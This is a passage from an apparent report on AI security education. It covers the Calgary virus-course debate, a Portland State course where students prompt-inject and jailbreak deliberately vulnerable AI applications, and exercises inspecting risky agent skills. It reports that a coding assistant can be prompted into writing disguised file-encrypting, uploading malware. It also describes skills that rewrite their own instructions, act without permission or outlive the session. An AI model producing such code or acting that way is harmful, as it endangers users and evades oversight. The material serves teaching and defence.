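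Anthropic's two deadlines, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, offer another way to test whether deadlines themselves make maintainers faster. If they do, the time to a patch should fall more for serious flaws. Maintainers already prioritise serious flaws, so the test has to compare how much patch times change in each group rather than the patch times themselves.

The most useful figures on participation would be the number of first-time finders, the number who return a year later, and the share of accepted reports that come from the most active few. Bounty platforms already hold this information and could publish it without naming anyone.

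## Evidence from teaching people to attack AI systems

Data from contests and bug bounties cover people who were already willing to try an attack. Courses reach some of them earlier, so studying courses may show what leads curious students to do AI security research. Teachers also face an objection that bounty organisers mostly avoid, that some of their students will misuse what they learn.

### The quarrel over writing viruses

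Universities argued over whether to teach students to write malware more than twenty years ago. In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course called "Computer Viruses and Malware". ITBusiness.ca reported that universities in the US and Europe already taught the subject, but that Calgary's students would create malicious software as coursework.

Antivirus professionals objected at once. eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy* quotes a joint statement in which two of their associations argued that nobody needs to write a new virus to understand how viruses work. Students could take apart existing viruses, or write a safe program that showed how an infection gets in but could not copy itself. This objection is better than the fear of training criminals because it would hold even if every student were honest.

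Others did fear accidents. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that there were already 80,000 viruses and the world didn't need more escaping from universities. His chief executive, Jan Hruska, said that people who had written viruses need not apply for jobs at Sophos, according to IT World Canada. Students who hoped the course would help them enter the industry therefore had some reason to worry that it would disqualify them.

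John Aycock, who taught the course, believed that professionals who want to stop viruses must be able to write them. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) quoted him critically. Doug Dagworthy, a research manager at a computing company, defended the course on different grounds, telling eWeek that real virus writers already had the tools they needed, so it would mostly arm "the good guys".

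George Ledin, who taught a similar course at Sonoma State University in California, wanted students to study current viruses and write their own. *Teaching Viruses and Worms* (Schneier, 2007) quotes him comparing this practice to a surgeon's clinical experience. In Internet News' *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class*, Ledin says computing professionals leave malware to antivirus companies, which he likens to doctors letting drug companies make all their decisions. Abrams, an antivirus company employee, agreed that IT staff knew too little about security but denied that writing a virus would teach them.

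Schneier sided with Ledin and reported that no new malware had escaped from the 2007 class. But he also said that no one in the class had written a virus for a project, so there may have been little to escape. He remarked in June, weeks after the spring semester, that the class had produced no supervillains. Ford and Allen, who also taught malware courses, at the Florida Institute of Technology, describe in *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008) how the dispute resumed that year when Newsweek wrote about Ledin's teaching.

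Some employers were more welcoming than Sophos. When Calgary added a course on spam and spyware in 2005, the head of the filtering company SurfControl said he would rather hire an engineer who had already studied such things, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. One company's view doesn't show that the industry had changed its mind. Aycock's *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry* explains that students in the new course also had to build defences against the spam and spyware they wrote. This partly answers Abrams, who thought students weren't learning that skill.

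Another objection concerned the curriculum. In 2011 Ledin used an article in Communications of the ACM to renew his call to teach malware, and the computer scientist Mark Guzdial thought he wanted every computing undergraduate to learn it. In *Let’s Teach Malware When It’s Ready*, Guzdial asked whether the subject was ready and what an undergraduate degree is for. The worry about readiness is reasonable in a field that changes quickly. One reader of Schneier's blog recalled a well-known professor who, in about 2005, was still presenting the threats of 1999 as new.

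### How Calgary tried to make the course safe

The University of Calgary admitted only its own fourth-year computing students to its hacking course, although people at Georgia Tech, the University of Michigan and the University of Hong Kong had asked about joining. eSecurity Planet's *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* reports that the university also planned to bring in a police speaker, a lawyer and a philosopher.

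Aycock and Barker (2004) report in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* that before students could use the laboratory, they had to spend about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics, and sign an agreement drawn up by the university's lawyers. Anyone who refused to sign could move to another computing course without penalty.

The laboratory was a brick-walled room with no outside network connection. Students worked in pairs, and a machine ran only after both partners had logged in, so a student who wanted to misuse it needed an accomplice. Nobody could carry a phone or a disk past a line of coloured tape on the floor, and Aycock deliberately removed his own phone in front of students.

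Aycock and Barker thought it would be useful to measure whether the ethics teaching, the agreement and the pairing worked, but had not done so. They also felt that a university should not try to give students particular values, so they instead taught what society expects of professionals and tested this with a written assignment. A student can pass such an assignment without intending to meet those expectations.

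A single class could not have provided much evidence about misuse. If one student in 50 went on to misuse the training, a class of 16 (the number Calgary expected) would contain no such student 72 per cent of the time. The critics had no figures either, because the course had not yet begun when they objected to it.

### When the target is an AI system

Isolation protects much less in a course on attacking chatbots than it did in Calgary's virus course. Calgary could lock its viruses in a room because they were files, but a jailbreak is usually text that a student can learn and retype at home. A chatbot course therefore depends more on ethics teaching and on the teacher's choice of target.

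*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University offered twice in 2024. Students first build applications around a language model, then compromise deliberately vulnerable ones through prompt injection, jailbreaks and other attacks. Having just built applications themselves, students can see why these fail, and they don't need to break into a stranger's product to practice.

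The course also covers using AI to attack people and ordinary software. Students have models write phishing messages and false news, then test how well models detect them. In one exercise, they use four or five prompts to have an AI coding assistant write a disguised program that encrypts files and uploads them to a server. Calgary's students needed a guarded laboratory and years of training to do comparable work.

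This strengthens Dagworthy's argument. If an ordinary coding assistant will write such a program in five prompts, a university adds little to the danger by showing students that the assistant can do so. The argument is weaker for attacks that few people can carry out, such as a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model. An advanced course on those attacks would train people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. A sensible policy might teach basic attacks openly and reserve advanced methods for smaller classes where the teacher knows the students.

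The complaint that the teaching of technique outpaces the teaching of ethics is also partly justified here. Feng and Baker-Robinson's published outline has no separate unit on law or ethics, whereas about a fifth of the Calgary course covered them. The Portland teachers may have discussed both in class, but people who use the published materials on their own would miss any such discussion.

The claim that defenders must know how to attack has better evidence. For *AI Security Literacy*, a proposal for teaching AI security in schools, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers that labelled about 79 per cent of test pictures correctly. They then altered the pictures slightly, using a simple attack and a more persistent one. With a small limit on the changes, the classifiers labelled 20 per cent correctly under the simple attack and 8 per cent under the persistent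 one. When the researchers doubled the limit, the figures fell to 6 per cent and 0.2 per cent.

A defender who knew only the simple attack would therefore overestimate the classifiers' robustness. That is a good reason for every defensive team to include someone who knows strong attacks. It doesn't show that every computing student should learn to build them, since some defenders could run tools that specialists have written.

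### Ways into the field

A beginner can now start learning AI security at school, at university or alone. Besides the Portland course, there is an activity that Wen, Chinn and Bai ran in two security courses at the University of Washington Tacoma, described in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026). Yocam and colleagues have built NeuralFortify, a browser platform for schools. People can also practise on CTF sites such as picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University hosts.

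| Route | What learners do | What they need first | Cost and places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portland State course | Build AI applications and attack them | Exercises use Python | University enrolment, with all materials free online |
| Washington Tacoma activity | Judge whether an AI agent's add-ons are safe to install | An introductory security course | 22 students in spring 2026, with free materials |
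| picoCTF | Solve online security challenges | No formal requirement | Free |
| NeuralFortify | Attack and defend small models in a browser | Written for US grades 6 to 8, about ages 11 to 14 | Schools pay a subscription |

Even with free materials, the work costs money. The Portland exercises have students compare paid commercial models with downloadable ones that they run on rented machines, so that they learn what each costs. Someone working alone has to cover those costs and has no teacher to ask. Feng and Baker-Robinson don't say how many outsiders have used their materials, so it is hard to tell whether publishing them has brought more people into the field. Publishing them does at least remove the barrier that stopped students elsewhere from joining the Calgary course.

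Other routes include contests, companies' own testing guides, and fellowships such as MATS, which select among applicants who want to do research. Sellers of bootcamps and professional certificates usually report their own results, which makes the evidence less reliable. A certificate shows that its holder passed the seller's test. A claim that most graduates found security jobs means little unless the seller also says how many people enrolled, how many dropped out and how many already worked in security. Yocam and colleagues, who sell NeuralFortify, do not claim that it works.

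### A survey of twelve professionals

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* whether training affects how seriously people take attacks on models. They surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning, recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni.

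They report that people with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no difference. They treat p-values below 0.05 as evidence of a link. For security, the p-values were 0.017 for work experience and 0.035 for education. For machine learning, the p-values were 0.101 for work experience and 0.056 for education.

The survey doesn't support that conclusion. The answers in the appendix are about how relevant security is to machine learning, which isn't quite concern, since a person can think a subject relevant without worrying about it. The answers also lean the other way:

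| Group | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security education (7 people) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No security education (5) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine-learning education (4) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No machine-learning education (8) | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Only one of the seven people with security education chose the strongest answer, compared with three of the five without it. People who had studied machine learning, by contrast, were more likely to choose it than those who had not. These groups are uncertain, because the paper reports five people with machine-learning education in its main text and four in its appendix.

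Kakkad and colleagues also miscalculated the p-value for their Fisher's exact test. This p-value is the probability of getting a split at least as unlikely as the observed one if training and opinion were unrelated. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 people have the security education, and 28 of them produce the split that the survey found. The published 0.035 is 28/792, which counts only that split. Including the other splits that are no more likely brings the total to 57 ways, or 0.07.

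The same correction raises the p-value for security work experience from 0.017 to 0.80, which is no evidence of a link. The paper's most striking p-value, 0.001 for education in privacy, comes partly from an arithmetic mistake. The published formula gives 0.18, and the full test gives 0.73. None of the six comparisons falls below 0.05 when calculated correctly. Even if one did, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time if there were no real links.

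With 12 people, the survey could have missed a large effect, so it doesn't show that training makes no difference either. It is more useful as a description of how a few professionals learn. Seven said they kept up with threats to machine learning, most often through social media. None mentioned CTFs, but they were asked for one sentence about their sources and might well have left out an exercise from the year before.

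### Fifteen students and two challenges

Kakkad and colleagues also built two CTF challenges for picoCTF and tried them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon, paying each $50 for an hour. The researchers asked for "security or CTF enthusiasts", and 14 of the 15 had used a CTF site before. Ten specialised in information security and only two in AI.

In the easier challenge, students trained a program by typing in sentences until it could sort bakery products with enough confidence. In the harder one, they had to corrupt the training data of a bakery's chatbot so it would misinterpret orders for a particular cookie. They had 15 minutes for each. Twelve students solved the easier challenge, and none solved the harder one.

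Only the harder challenge was an attack, and no student completed it. They may have needed more time, since nearly half thought 15 minutes was too short and suggested about 30. The instructions may also have been a problem, as some students found them hard to follow. Either way, the study can't show that CTFs teach people to attack AI systems.

The study did record changes in attitude. After the challenges, more students thought CTFs were a good way to learn about machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. As a group, the students became slightly less keen on CTFs for learning security in general. Their interest in machine learning was already high and did not change. The students were paid volunteers answering questions from the people who had built the challenges, so politeness may partly explain the favourable changes.

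Nine of the students said they had learned about attacks on websites from CTFs, and nine said the same of cryptography, but only one had learned any adversarial machine learning that way. Students who follow the usual CTF route may therefore get into software security without encountering AI security.

All nine students who preferred to learn through CTFs had degrees in computing subjects. The two who did not prefer CTFs were a psychologist and one of the two electrical engineering students. The sample is tiny, but if CTFs mostly appeal to people who already enjoy computing puzzles, they will do little to bring in the experts on medicine or culture whom red teams lack.

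### Judging an AI agent's add-ons

Wen and colleagues taught students to inspect agent skills rather than attack them. An agent skill is an add-on that extends what an AI agent can do. It contains instructions in ordinary language and may include a small program. The agent keeps following those instructions until the user removes the skill.

Students examined three skills for an AI agent, each useful but risky. One could add new instructions to itself, another let the agent act without asking permission, and the third kept the agent running after the user had finished. The code that came with the skills was harmless, so students who read only the code would miss the problem. The students wrote down whether they would install each skill, ran an automatic scanner, and then reconsidered their decisions.

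In class, students tended to decide that a skill was safe once they found nothing wrong with its code. People who come from software security bring good habits, but those habits lead them to examine the code even when the danger is in the skill's written instructions.

Eleven of the 22 students answered questions before and after. On a scale of one to five, their average confidence in carrying out such an inspection rose from 2.7 to 4.2, and in deciding whether to install a skill from 3.3 to 4.4. Six of the 11 also described what to check more specifically afterwards, which is somewhat better evidence of learning than their confidence ratings.

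Confidence can be misleading, though. Before the lesson, students rated their ability to decide higher than any other ability, yet in class they tended to pass skills they should have questioned. Wen and colleagues didn't collect the worksheets, which would have shown whether the students' judgements improved. They plan to collect them in a larger study, with skills the students haven't seen. A fairer test would also include some safe skills, because all three examples carried a risk and a student who objected to everything would have looked perceptive.

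### A framework for schools

Yocam and colleagues want this teaching to start much earlier. Their framework divides AI security literacy into six areas, including privacy, manipulation and attacks on models, and describes three levels in each. In the area closest to AI security research, a beginner knows that a small change to an input can fool a model. A pupil at the middle level can carry out an attack and apply a defence, and one at the top level can test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

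On NeuralFortify, pupils fool an image classifier, copy it by querying it and using its outputs, and then defend it. In another exercise, they reword a real scam message until a filter misses it, then switch sides and decide how strict the filter should be. Critics of the Calgary course would probably object more strongly to these exercises, since the pupils are about 12. But nobody needs a lesson to learn that scams can be reworded, and pupils who have beaten a filter may also be harder to scam.

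The framework requires anyone who teaches pupils to attack a model to also teach them why and when they shouldn't. Ethics runs through all six areas but has no levels of its own, so a teacher has no clear way to tell whether a pupil has learned it. Rules alone may not be enough. Yocam and colleagues cite a study of university students' use of AI in which ethical belief predicted behaviour but knowing the policy did not. Only about a third of US teachers in a 2025 survey said their school even had an AI policy.

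Yocam and colleagues collected no data from pupils, and they describe the framework as grounded in evidence but not validated. They plan to have teachers rate it, interview pupils as they work through questions, and check whether the six areas are distinct before testing whether the platform improves scores. This order is sensible because the final result would tell us little if the test measured the wrong thing.

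The platform already records each pupil's score, time, attempts and use of hints, which would help measure skill. Researchers couldn't easily use these records to find out who later entered the field, because pupils log in with only a username and deleting a class removes its records. That is the right choice for children, but it means any long-term study would need separate consent from families.

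### From interest to participation

These projects mostly measure interest or confidence, and none reports what its students did afterwards. Interest doesn't guarantee skill, and neither guarantees participation. The Carnegie Mellon students were interested but couldn't finish the attack in the time they had. A student who could finish it might still take a better-paid job in software, lose access to the models she wants to test, or decide that the legal risk isn't worth it. Some students would also have entered the field without a course, since many of the people who first attacked chatbots had taught themselves.

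Courses may attract people who already meant to do AI security research, and this possibility is the hardest to deal with. If a university reported that 30 per cent of its graduates were doing such research, readers couldn't tell how many had planned to before they enrolled. A course with more qualified applicants than places could solve this by choosing among them at random, with researchers then following all of them, including those who lost the draw.

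The study would need to be much larger than any of these classes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10 per cent of applicants would be doing AI security research two years later without the course and 20 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Several universities could pool their applicants, or an online course with limited teaching staff could run the draw.

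Researchers should test students' skill with unfamiliar problems at the end of the course and again six months later. To measure participation, they could count accepted flaw reports, papers and jobs after one, two and three years. Public records would miss a red teamer whose contract forbids her to discuss her findings, so researchers would also have to ask people what work they do, without asking what they found. They should count people who carried on as well as people who started, because a course that attracts many beginners may keep few of them.

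The same study could examine misuse and disclosure. Half the classes could teach law and ethics before any attacks, as Calgary did, and the other half at the end. If students agreed beforehand to some unannounced exercises, teachers could leave a flaw in a practice service that has a reporting address and record who reports it there, who posts it publicly and who says nothing. This would be better evidence of what students have learned about disclosure than a written ethics assignment. The study would reveal less about serious misuse, which is probably too rare to show up even among 400 people.

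Comparing people by gender or country would require even more participants. Kakkad and colleagues asked their professionals for their gender but did not publish results by gender, which is reasonable with 12 people. Suppose 40 of the 200 people in a course were women, and 30 per cent of those women were still doing the work a year later. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 18 to 46 per cent, a range too wide in most cases to show a difference from men. Courses that recorded enrolment, completion and later work in the same way could combine their figures over several years. They would also need to ask people why they left, because the totals would not distinguish those who found a better job from those who feared a lawsuit.
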